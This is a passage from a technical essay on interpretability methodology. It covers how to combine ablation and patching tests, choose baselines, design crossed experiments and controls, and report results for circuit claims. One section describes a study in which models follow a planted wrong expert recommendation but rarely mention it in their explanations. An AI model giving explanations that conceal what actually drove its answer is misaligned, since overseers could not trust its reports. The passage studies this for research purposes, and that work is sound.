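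### Grouping tests before counting them

A *grouped rule* treats tests that share a source of error, either a baseline or a set of corrupted prompts, as one group. The researcher reduces each group to one verdict and accepts the claim only if every group supports it.

The rule is most useful when the groups are unequal. If three tests share one baseline and a fourth uses another, the researcher could require the fourth test and at least two of the other three to pass. This accepts 72% of true claims and 3.2% of false ones. Requiring all four tests to pass accepts almost as many false claims (3.0%) but only 41% of true ones.

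With two groups of two tests, a group's verdict can require one test to pass or both. Requiring both is the same as the all-must-pass rule. In the next table, each group has an artefact with probability 0.15 when the claim is false. "Linked" means that if one group has its artefact, the other has its own with probability 0.5. Tests of true claims err independently.

| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted, independent artefacts | Linked artefacts | One artefact in both groups |
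|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one pass in each group | 92% | 6.1% | 10.2% | 16.1% |
| Three of four | 82% | 5.2% | 9.3% | 15.1% |
| All four | 41% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 15.0% |

When the four tests form two pairs, the three-of-four rule already requires a pass from each pair, so grouping changes little. If the researcher groups tests whose errors are independent, the lenient version accepts 13% of false claims, compared with 2.7% for the three-of-four rule.

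The grouped rule works better with larger groups. With five tests on each baseline and three passes required in each group, it accepts 89% of true claims and 2.3% of false ones. Repeating tests on one baseline reduces the independent errors that would otherwise cause the rule to reject true claims. It can't reduce the false acceptance rate below $0.15^2=2.25\%$, the probability that both artefacts occur.

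That floor depends on the groups having different weaknesses. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the proportions of tests in each group that err on a component, one test from each group will both err with probability

$$\mathbb E[w_1]\,\mathbb E[w_2]+\operatorname{Cov}(w_1,w_2).$$

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods and shows that using different methods lowers the probability that several programs fail together. For causal tests, this benefit disappears if both groups of tests tend to err on the same components.

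Shared prompts can make tests of a false claim pass in every group. Suppose one group of tests replaces component $P$'s activation with its value on the matched prompt with exchanged names, and the other uses a mean over all such prompts. If every clean prompt has the names in the order "John, Mary, John", both baselines replace $+1$ with $-1$, and both groups support the false claim that $P$ tracks the repeated name. Backup components can cause the opposite error by making tests of a true claim fail in every group.

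To check that two groups' artefacts are independent, a researcher needs components known not to have the role. Among 100 of them, the artefacts would occur together on about two if they were independent and on seven or eight if they were linked. That difference would be visible but easy to misjudge from one sample, and rarer artefacts would require many more components. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli describe a similar limit for software that must almost never fail. They argue that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

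## When tests with different baselines disagree, is one of them wrong?

Two tests with different baselines can disagree without either being wrong, because changing the baseline can change the quantity being measured. For the same reason, two tests that agree may not have replicated each other. Splitting tests between two baselines therefore adds evidence only if both baselines test the same claim. This condition applies to every calculation so far that treats a second baseline as a check on the first.

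### Three circuits tested in different ways

Miller and colleagues appear to have been the first to make the objection systematically. They retested three published circuits while varying the method. For the IOI circuit, they started from Wang and colleagues' mean-ablation test, which had given the score of 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
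| Use resampled ABC activations instead of means | Lower (statistically significant for heads, not for connections) |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Compute the means over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at specific positions. Tested in that form, the circuit had a median score well over 100%, meaning it preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues think such a score would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to a different one.

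The Docstring circuit completes argument names in Python documentation in a small model with four attention layers. Its discoverers tested it by resampling whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit scored much better with means than with resampled values. The choice of inserted value could therefore have made the discoverers more or less confident in the same circuit.

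The Sports Players circuit shows most clearly why the scores differ. It locates where the model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model leaves an accuracy of about 33%, the rate for random guessing among three sports. Resample ablation leaves 0%, because the athlete in the corrupted prompt always plays a different sport and the inserted activations point to that sport. The circuit on its own also scores 0% with resampled values, but does far better with means. With means, the circuit only has to supply enough information to beat a guess. With resampled values, it has to outweigh wrong information from the rest of the model. (The circuit's discoverers wanted to find where the recall happens, not to isolate everything the model needs for it, so the 0% doesn't refute them.)

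Miller and colleagues also examined a Tracr model, which is compiled from a known program. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and resample ablation preserves it, so the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

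In 2023, Conmy and colleagues evaluated three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although all three algorithms used or approximated resample ablation. None fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the resample-ablation circuit, and made all three work on connections, each recovered it perfectly. The same mismatch can affect measurements of error correlation on components with known roles. If those roles were established with a different baseline from the tests, the tests will all be marked wrong on the same components, and their errors will look strongly correlated even though each test measured its own quantity correctly.

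### The choice to output a name

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They say researchers should use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if they take that behavior as given. Every IOI and ABC prompt should be completed with a name, so ablating with a mean over either kind of prompt preserves the behavior.

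The metric also matters. In a constructed example, a head adds 4 to the logit of every name, and the only possible next words are "Mary", "John" and "the".

| | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 14 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 94% |
| Head set to its mean | 14 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 94% |
| Head set to zero | 10 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 27% |

Zero ablation reveals the head's role if the researcher measures probability, but not if the researcher measures the logit difference, which stays at 4. The results of 94% and 27% don't conflict, because the head is essential for producing a name but doesn't affect the choice between the two names.

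Li and Janson instead treat different ablations as better or worse measurements of one quantity, the performance a model loses when it no longer has a component's information about the prompt. They argue that optimal ablation measures this best, because the extra loss under any other fixed value comes from spoofing.

Their argument holds for claims about information that varies between prompts. In the toy network where component $A$ always equals 5, zero ablation supports the false claim that $A$ carries information about the input. Saying that zero ablation tested a different claim would be a poor defence, because the researcher had already fixed the claim to be tested. If every disagreement between baselines were treated as a difference in the question being tested, no baseline could ever give a wrong result.

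But optimal ablation can't detect the role of the head that adds 4 to every name, because the best constant over IOI prompts is the value the head already has, so the measured loss is zero. If the prompts also included ordinary text on which the head adds nothing, no single constant would match its output on all of them, and ablating it would have a measurable effect. The result of optimal ablation therefore also depends on the choice of prompts, and the method gives the best answer only for information that varies among them.

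In Li and Janson's split between deletion and spoofing, spoofing also covers two different things. When zeroing a head causes more damage than replacing its output with the optimal constant, the model may need the head's constant output, or the zero vector may disrupt later layers. One way to investigate this is to compare the ablation with other perturbations of the same size at the same place, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does for a vision model. If those perturbations do as much damage, the large effect is weak evidence that the model needs that particular constant.

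The role claim usually settles whether a test is wrong, though neither position does so in every case. If the claim predicts the same result under both baselines and the results differ, at least one test has gone wrong. If it predicts an effect under only one baseline, the tests should disagree.

### Patching a component and removing it

Two baselines can also disagree about information that does vary between prompts. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified model in which several components, which he calls carriers, each add a contribution to a score:

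$$s(x)=b+\sum_i u_i(x).$$

The model makes one decision if $s(x)$ is positive and the other if it is negative. A researcher takes a prompt $x_B$ with a negative score and tries to change the decision, using activations from a prompt $x_A$ with a positive score. Replacing carrier $i$'s contribution with a value $c$ changes the score by $c-u_i(x_B)$, which gives

$$\text{patching: } u_i(x_A)-u_i(x_B),\qquad \text{removal: } -u_i(x_B).$$

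Patching depends on the contrast between the two prompts, whereas removal depends only on the carrier's contribution to $x_B$. Khemais shows that neither quantity limits the other. He removes a carrier by editing the model's weights, but proves that for a single component this gives the same result as editing its activation during the run, so removal here is equivalent to zero ablation.

Suppose two carriers each contribute $-0.5$ on $x_B$ and $1$ on $x_A$, and $b=0.2$. (Khemais's construction is the same except with $b=0$.) The score is $-0.8$ on $x_B$ and $2.2$ on $x_A$. The table shows the score on $x_B$ after each replacement, including replacement with the mean of the two prompts.

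| Carriers replaced | With zero | With the mean, 0.25 | With the value from $x_A$, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.3 | −0.05 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

Patching either carrier alone changes the decision, but removing it or setting it to its mean doesn't, because the other carrier keeps the score negative. Applying any of the three interventions to both carriers changes the decision.

All three single-carrier results are correct, even though one is a pass and two are failures. The tests are not replications of each other. Each carrier is sufficient to change the decision when it takes its value from $x_A$, and neither is necessary for the original decision.

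The choice of replacement value is enough to produce this disagreement. The pattern resembles self-repair, but the carriers in this model don't respond to each other. It also differs from the gap between noising and denoising that Vaidyanathan and colleagues traced to interactions. The score here is a plain sum, so noising and denoising a carrier would have effects of exactly the same size.

Khemais found a similar pattern in a small transformer trained to look up paired items. Patching its first-layer MLP changed the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs. Ablating the same site left the answer correct on 57% of inputs, so the two tests differed, but the ablation still caused many errors. The theorem shows only that such disagreements can occur, not how common they are. It also assumes that removing one carrier leaves the others unchanged. In 39 ablations of trained networks, the more this assumption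 failed, the worse the simplified model predicted the ablated network's answers (rank correlation −0.83).

### Different circuits for the same computation

Searches for a whole circuit can disagree even when they use the same baseline, task and metric. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of increasing size. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, so that "A B C D … A B C" continues with "D". They ran the search separately for tokens in four bands of training-data frequency and for a mixed control condition, with three independent data sets for each.

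The circuits looked specialised. Those from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and the bootstrap confidence intervals for this difference excluded zero in all five models. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared only 37% of the connections found in either.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits computed. Adding the connections found for only one band to those shared by all five conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on that band. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the connections shared by all five and the full circuit. Repeated searches on a single band also gave different circuits, but each worked about equally well on another search's data.

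To check that their method does not always report good transfer, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers with two separate routes to an answer, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two routes. In all six, the components specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

The evidence for the main result comes from one family of models, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement. The search also decides on each connection once for all token positions, so it could miss specialisation at particular positions. Still, the result suggests another explanation for the disagreement among Mahale's IOI circuits. If the model has redundant routes, two circuits with few connections in common can both be sufficient for a task. Both searches are wrong only if the researcher claims that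 each has found the one circuit the model uses.

The way a researcher tests a circuit can hide this redundancy. Makou and colleagues scored the fully shared core in two ways, by keeping only its selected connections (the stricter test) or by keeping every outgoing connection from its components (the looser test). The looser test raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. Which test is appropriate depends on the role claimed for the circuit. If the claim names particular connections, only the stricter test addresses it, and Miller and colleagues also recommend that test for such claims. The stricter test doesn't always give the lower score, though, since ablating connections raised the IOI circuit's score.

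### When a difference between tests is only noise

Researchers should also check that two tests really disagree before explaining why. Makou and colleagues found that connections specific to one band helped that band slightly more than the others. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models with resample ablation but in none with mean ablation, and it almost disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that resampling probably created the advantage.

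The table gives the size of the advantage in accuracy, calculated from their results.

| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.016 | −0.001 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

In the three largest models, the advantage was larger with mean ablation than with resampling, but it was not significant because the estimates were less certain. Zero ablation reduced accuracy in these models to nearly nothing, which left little room for any advantage to appear. These results don't show that the methods disagree, so the case that the advantage is an artefact of resampling is weak.

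Makou and colleagues make this point about their second task, where one model showed an advantage only with resampling. They compared the ablations directly and found no difference that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

A direct comparison has its own standard error. If two tests have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, and their sampling errors have a correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

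$$\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2}.$$

If two tests each have a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the difference between their estimates is 0.14 when their errors are independent and 0.063 when they are correlated at 0.8. A gap of 0.15 would be significant only in the correlated case. Running both tests on the same prompts makes their agreement weaker evidence but makes a real disagreement easier to detect, because the sampling error they share cancels out in the difference.

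### Stating the quantity before combining results

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study tries to measure its *estimand*. For the ablation tests here, it is

$$\theta=\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[m(M(x))-m(M_A(x,a))\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of clean prompts, $m$ the metric and $a$ the replacement value, which may depend on $x$. Changing any of them can change $\theta$. For noising, Vaidyanathan and colleagues identify the estimand with the *natural indirect effect* from causal mediation analysis, whose definition includes the corrupted prompt. Two researchers who both report "the indirect effect of head 8.6" may therefore be measuring different effects if they used different corruptions.

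Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should state the estimand, the kinds of intervention that define it, and the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. They point out that papers use words such as "circuit" for different estimands, which makes results hard to compare. In their analysis, ablating a circuit supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but doesn't show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit. Makou and colleagues' interchangeable circuits are an example of explanations that such a test can't tell apart.

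Stating the estimand changes how a researcher should combine the results. Suppose the claim that head 8.6 carries information about which name is repeated has a prior of 0.1, and passing a test with a suitable baseline has a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose the head also has a large average activation, so it passes a zero-ablation test with probability 0.7 whether the claim is true or false. Passing that test has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the head passes both tests, the posterior is 0.31, the same as after the suitable test alone. Giving both tests a ratio of 4 would raise it to 0.64.

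Pass rules can also reject true claims. Suppose a head does make the model output a name. Tests with ABC means will miss this role, so a grouped rule that requires a pass from each baseline would reject the claim however many tests the researcher ran.

Published papers rarely state the assumptions needed to judge such cases, according to Lin and Liu's *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, which also lists the three assumptions behind activation patching given earlier. They checked ten interpretability papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would support a causal claim. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Five presented a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions the causal claim needs, and three more did so in part.

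Two people then coded 30 papers. They again found no section dedicated to assumptions, and judged that between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, where a section on assumptions would rarely be visible, which weakens this evidence. They also agreed only modestly about what counted as disclosure (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu chose the original ten papers deliberately, so neither figure estimates how common the problem is across the field.

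They propose that a paper should:

- say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim
- name the strategy that supports the claim
- list the assumptions in a numbered section
- test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed

This list needs an addition for tests with different baselines, because Lin and Liu's three assumptions for activation patching don't include the replacement value. Two papers could disclose the same assumptions but measure different quantities because one uses zero ablation and the other uses mean ablation. For head 8.6, it might be enough to state "the average drop in logit difference on IOI prompts, with both name orders equally common, when the head's output at the last token takes its value from an ABC prompt with the same template".

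## Which further tests add the most independent evidence?

Suppose a researcher noises head 8.6, patches its paths to the Name Movers, and runs the circuit test with and without it, using activations from ABC prompts every time. The head passes all three tests. The best fourth test is one that the head would probably fail if a shared artefact had produced the three passes.

| Added test | Artefact it could expose | What it shares with the first three |
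|---|---|---|
| More prompts of the same kind | A chance effect of the particular prompts | Baseline, kind of corruption, metric |
| Another metric on the same runs | An effect that appears only in the logit difference | Everything that happens during the run |
| Another baseline | Damage from the inserted vector | Clean prompts, metric, and the corrupted prompts if the new baseline uses them |
| Another corruption | Unintended differences between the prompts | Clean prompts, metric, type of baseline |
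| Weights, or a prediction about new behaviour | A flaw in the replacement value or the corruption | Little, though a test of new behaviour may use the same metric |

Testing more prompts adds the least independent evidence once the sampling error is small. Computing another metric takes almost no extra work if the researcher has saved the outputs, but it won't reveal whether a run was disrupted.

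The choice among the other additions depends on which flaw is most likely. As in the Bayesian example, suppose the prior is 0.1 and an artefact makes all three tests pass on 15% of false claims. Suppose also that the baseline causes the artefact on 10% of false claims and the corrupted prompts cause it on the other 5%. On the affected claims, a new test that keeps the flawed ingredient also passes, while one that replaces it passes with probability 0.2. True claims pass each test with probability 0.8, so the claim's probability after three passes is 0.27.

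| Fourth test | Probability of the claim if it passes |
|---|---|
| Same baseline, same corrupted prompts | 0.23 |
| Same type of baseline, new corruption | 0.29 |
| New baseline, same corrupted prompts | 0.39 |
| New baseline and new corruption | 0.60 |
| Weight check that 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones pass | 0.36 |

If the corrupted prompts were the more likely source of error, the values 0.29 and 0.39 would be swapped. The weight check is independent of the other tests, but it adds little evidence because most false claims would also pass it.

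*Case Study*, an assessment of the IOI circuit on the Mechanistic Validity website, counts the patching and ablation results as evidence from one family of methods and the weights as partial evidence from another. The weights show that the Name Movers can copy names, but only a causal test can establish whether the model relies on those heads for a given prompt.

### Crossing baselines with prompt sets

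A pass is most convincing when the fourth test changes both the ablation baseline and the set of corrupted prompts. But if that test fails, the researcher can't tell which change caused the failure. A *crossed design* solves this by running every test with every combination of baseline and prompt set.

The next table gives invented results for one test, ablating head 8.6 in a clean run. Each figure is the average drop in logit difference. One baseline is the head's activation on the matched corrupted prompt, and the other is its mean activation over the corrupted set.

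| Baseline | ABC | Only the last name changed | Names exchanged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Mean over the set | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The *baseline effect* is the difference between the row averages, which is 0.4. The *prompt effect* is the variation among the column averages, from 0.2 to 1.0. If these two effects simply added up, each cell would equal

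$$\text{row average}+\text{column average}-\text{overall average}.$$

For the matched prompt with exchanged names, this gives $0.8+1.0-0.6=1.2$, but the table has 1.4. Such differences are the *interaction*. They also appear as changes in the gap between the two baselines, which is 0.4 with ABC prompts, 0 when only the last name changes, and 0.8 when the names are exchanged.

Suppose a drop above 0.3 counts as a pass. The head passes in four of the six cells, but both failures are in the column where the corruption changes the repeated name and leaves the first two names alone. If the head carries information about which name is repeated, the drop there should be large, because the name that was wrong in the original prompt is correct in the corrupted one. The other two corruptions also change the first two names, so the head probably responds mainly to those names or their order.

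A true claim would usually produce a clear drop in all six cells. An artefact of one baseline would produce larger drops in that baseline's row, and an artefact of one corruption would produce larger drops in that corruption's column. This assumes the claim predicts an effect under every combination of baseline and corruption. If it doesn't, the cells may differ without any error.

Changing one ingredient at a time, starting from the matched ABC prompt, would fill only four of the six cells. Adding up the changes would predict a drop of $0.4+1.4-0.8=1.0$ for the mean over exchanged prompts, but the drop in the table is 0.6. In Mahale's comparison of IOI circuits, ablation method and corruption interacted strongly, so researchers probably shouldn't assume such gaps are small.

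The researcher needs the results for individual prompts, because six averages alone aren't enough to tell an interaction from noise. If every cell uses the same clean prompts, the researcher can calculate the gap between the baselines for each prompt, first with exchanged names and then with only the last name changed, and subtract the second gap from the first. This difference averages 0.8 in the example. With a standard deviation of 2 across 400 prompts, the standard error of that average is $2/\sqrt{400}=0.1$, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

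Path patching and the circuit test would each have their own table. The same pattern in all three tables would add little evidence, because tests in the same cell share both an ablation baseline and a set of corrupted prompts. Most of the new evidence comes from comparing across rows and across columns.

### Baselines that only look different

The two baselines in the example are less independent than they seem, because both inherit any accidental feature that the corrupted prompts share. Zero ablation and a mean over ordinary text both avoid this problem. But zero ablation can't fill a row of the crossed table, because it would give the same result in every column.

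*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a rerun that used this kind of mean. The researchers studied five models on six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they defined the circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts. They set this circuit to zero and measured accuracy on its own task and on the other five. Then they repeated the ablations, replacing each component with its mean over the corrupted prompts of the task they were measuring.

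Across the 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers chose the neurons. The main conclusion also held under both types of ablation. With one selection method, ablating a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit, but only by 0.7 percentage points with zero ablation and 1.6 points with mean ablation. For neuron circuits, the differences were 29.4 and 36.1 points.

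This agreement makes it unlikely that the zero vector produced the main findings, unless the components' means were themselves close to zero. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the corrupted prompts, because both selection methods multiply a gradient-like quantity by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. Both ablations therefore tested circuits that depended on the same kind of corruption. For the science questions, the corrupted prompt only reorders the answer options, so a component that recalls the relevant fact could be missing from the circuit, whatever baseline the later ablation used.

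The selection method probably mattered more than the baseline. The component circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Three ablations of off-by-one addition

A rerun is more informative when one of the baselines contains nothing from the corrupted prompts. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave language models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". With 16 examples, Gemma-2 (9B) continued the pattern correctly 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues traced the step of adding one to six attention heads. They ablated these heads by replacing their outputs with those from a matched prompt of ordinary sums, with their mean output over 100 ordinary-addition prompts, or with zeros.

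All three ablations reduced accuracy on the off-by-one task to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Ablating six random heads with the matched baseline changed little.

The zero ablation is the most valuable of the three. Ye and colleagues found that, on ordinary sums, the same heads together promote the ordinary answer. Inserting the heads' activations from those prompts could therefore push the model towards "6" as well as remove the extra step. Setting the activations to zero doesn't add that push, and the model still answered "6". General damage is also unlikely to explain this result, because it would probably have produced some wrong sums.

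The agreement could have other explanations. All three ablations used off-by-one prompts, the same accuracy measure and the same six heads, which Ye and colleagues had found by path patching with ordinary-addition prompts. The scores were also at their limits of 0% and 100%, so the ablations could have had quite different effects on the logits without the difference appearing in the scores.

Ye and colleagues also added the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones to unrelated prompts such as "2=2, 3=". Together, the outputs raised the logit of the next number up, in this case "4". This test replaces no activation, so a bad ablation baseline can't explain the result. They also ablated the six heads while the model shifted letters of the alphabet by two places. Accuracy fell substantially but not to zero, so the heads seem to contribute to that task without accounting for all of it.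 They left an analysis of the heads' weights to future work.

### Random heads and shuffled donors

A control can measure an artefact more directly than a second baseline can, by applying the same intervention where the claimed information is absent.

The simplest control is to change the same number of randomly chosen components, which shows how much damage or improvement comes from changing that many anywhere in the model. But this may be too weak a test. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroing component circuits did far more damage than zeroing random sets of the same size and type. With one selection method, the difference averaged 56% of the models' normal accuracy. By that standard the circuits mattered for their tasks, but zeroing other tasks' circuits did almost as much damage.

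Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, combined a random-head control with a control for copied words. The task was to learn a rule from examples in the prompt, such as ABA, where the third word in each group repeats the first. Wessel gave three models a prompt with one example and inserted activations from a *donor* prompt with ten. The table shows accuracy on the ABA rule. "Induction heads" are the heads that Wessel's analysis linked to applying the rule.

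| Inserted activations | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| Induction heads, matched donor | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Induction heads, shuffled donor | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| Random heads | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |

The matched donor includes the test prompt's own example. The shuffled donor follows the same rule but shares no words with the test prompt, so its gains can't come from copying those words. The shuffled donor preserved 69% of the gain in Gemma, all of it in Llama and 52% in Qwen. The rest of the gain in Gemma and Qwen may depend on particular words. Random heads didn't help in Gemma but raised accuracy by 7 points in Llama, so some of the 23.5-point gain in Llama may not be specific to the induction heads.

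A shuffled donor still has the same rule, layout and number of examples as the matched one, so Wessel also changed the rule. Wessel gave Gemma a prompt with two words and no examples, and added donor activations from the induction heads and a later group of heads. With an ABA donor, Gemma repeated the first word 56% of the time, and with an ABB donor it repeated the second word 72.5% of the time. The prompt was the same in both cases, so the change of answer must have come from the donor.

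### Controls specific to the claimed information

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, makes this a general requirement. A control should lack the information named in the claim but otherwise match the intervention as closely as possible. Only the part of the intervention's effect that exceeds the control's counts as evidence.

Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert recommends a wrong option. The models often followed the advice but rarely mentioned it when explaining their answers. The experiments tested whether the model still uses the identity of the recommended option while it writes the explanation.

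In Llama-3.2-3B, one direction in the residual stream tracked the recommended option closely ($R^2=0.955$). Erasing it changed the prediction for the explanation's first word 0.28% as much as changing the recommendation did. Erasing a random direction with the same statistical spread as the activations had a significantly smaller effect, which supported the claim. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the option labels and fitted another direction with the same procedure. That direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect, above the 50% limit set before the test. A stricter control can therefore reverse a conclusion, although the effects here are tiny and scrambling also changed which pairs of options appeared together.

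A control also has to change the activation by about as much as the tested direction does. In Llama-3.2-1B, one result met Eftekharizadeh's rule, but the tested direction had changed the activation about three times as much as the scrambled control and twelve times as much as the random one. Eftekharizadeh therefore reported this imbalance with the pass. Failing a control leaves the claim unestablished for that intervention but doesn't show that the model never uses the information.

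A control of this kind would have caught the error about component $P$. The original donor, "Mary, John, Mary", changes both the order of the first two names and the repeated name. The control donor "Mary, John, John" changes the order but keeps John as the repeated name.

| Component | Drop with "Mary, John, Mary" | Drop with "Mary, John, John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$, which tracks the repeated name | 4 | 0 | 4 |
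| $P$, which tracks the order | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the effect of the name order. It also cancels any harm that both donors' activations cause just by coming from another prompt, but not harm that only one donor's activations cause.

### Cost and selective reporting

A crossed design takes little compute for one head but a lot for a search over many heads. With 500 prompts and six cells, ablating one head takes 3,000 runs, and ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 432,000, in addition to the runs that supply the replacement values. A researcher could search under one combination and cross only the heads that score highest. Because the researcher selected those heads for their high scores, their scores under that combination will tend to be too high, so the crossed table needs fresh prompts.

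Writing a second set of corrupted prompts is often harder than running it, because the new set has to change the intended information without repeating the first set's accidental changes. In an early version of one experiment, Eftekharizadeh deleted the expert's sentence, which shifted all the later tokens and invalidated the result. Replacing the sentence with neutral text of the same length avoided the shift. Even swapping one option letter for another changed both which option the expert recommended and whether the advice agreed with the answer the model had to explain. New corruptions are fairly easy to write with IOI templates. For science questions, changing the right answer without reordering the options may require a new question.

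Testing more combinations also gives researchers more chances to pick a favourable result. If a false claim passes in each of six combinations independently with probability 0.2, it passes in at least one with probability $1-0.8^6=0.74$. Shared errors lower this figure, but reporting only the best combination would still be misleading.

Eftekharizadeh guarded against this by dividing the questions into three groups, the first for developing the methods, the second for settling the remaining choices and the third for the final test. Eftekharizadeh also set the rules for judging the results before the final test. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the second group, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the third group the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

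### What to report

A paper that presents several tests as joint evidence for a role claim should state:

- the combinations of baseline and corruption under which the claim predicts an effect
- every combination the researcher ran, including the failures, and whether the choice came before or after the results
- the result of each control, and how much it changed the activation compared with the main intervention
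- the ingredients that each pair of tests shares

The table below shows how the last item could look for four tests of head 8.6. Every pair of tests shares the clean prompts and the metric, so a prediction about new sentences or a check of the weights would be a good fifth test.

| Pair of tests | Shared ingredients |
|---|---|
| Noising with ABC prompts; circuit test with ABC means | ABC prompts, clean prompts, metric |
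| Noising with ABC prompts; zero ablation | Clean prompts, metric, vulnerability to backup heads |
| Noising with ABC prompts; noising with only the last name changed | Type of baseline, clean prompts, metric, vulnerability to backup heads |
| Circuit test with ABC means; zero ablation | Clean prompts, metric |
| Circuit test with ABC means; noising with only the last name changed | Clean prompts, metric |
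| Zero ablation; noising with only the last name changed | Clean prompts, metric, vulnerability to backup heads |
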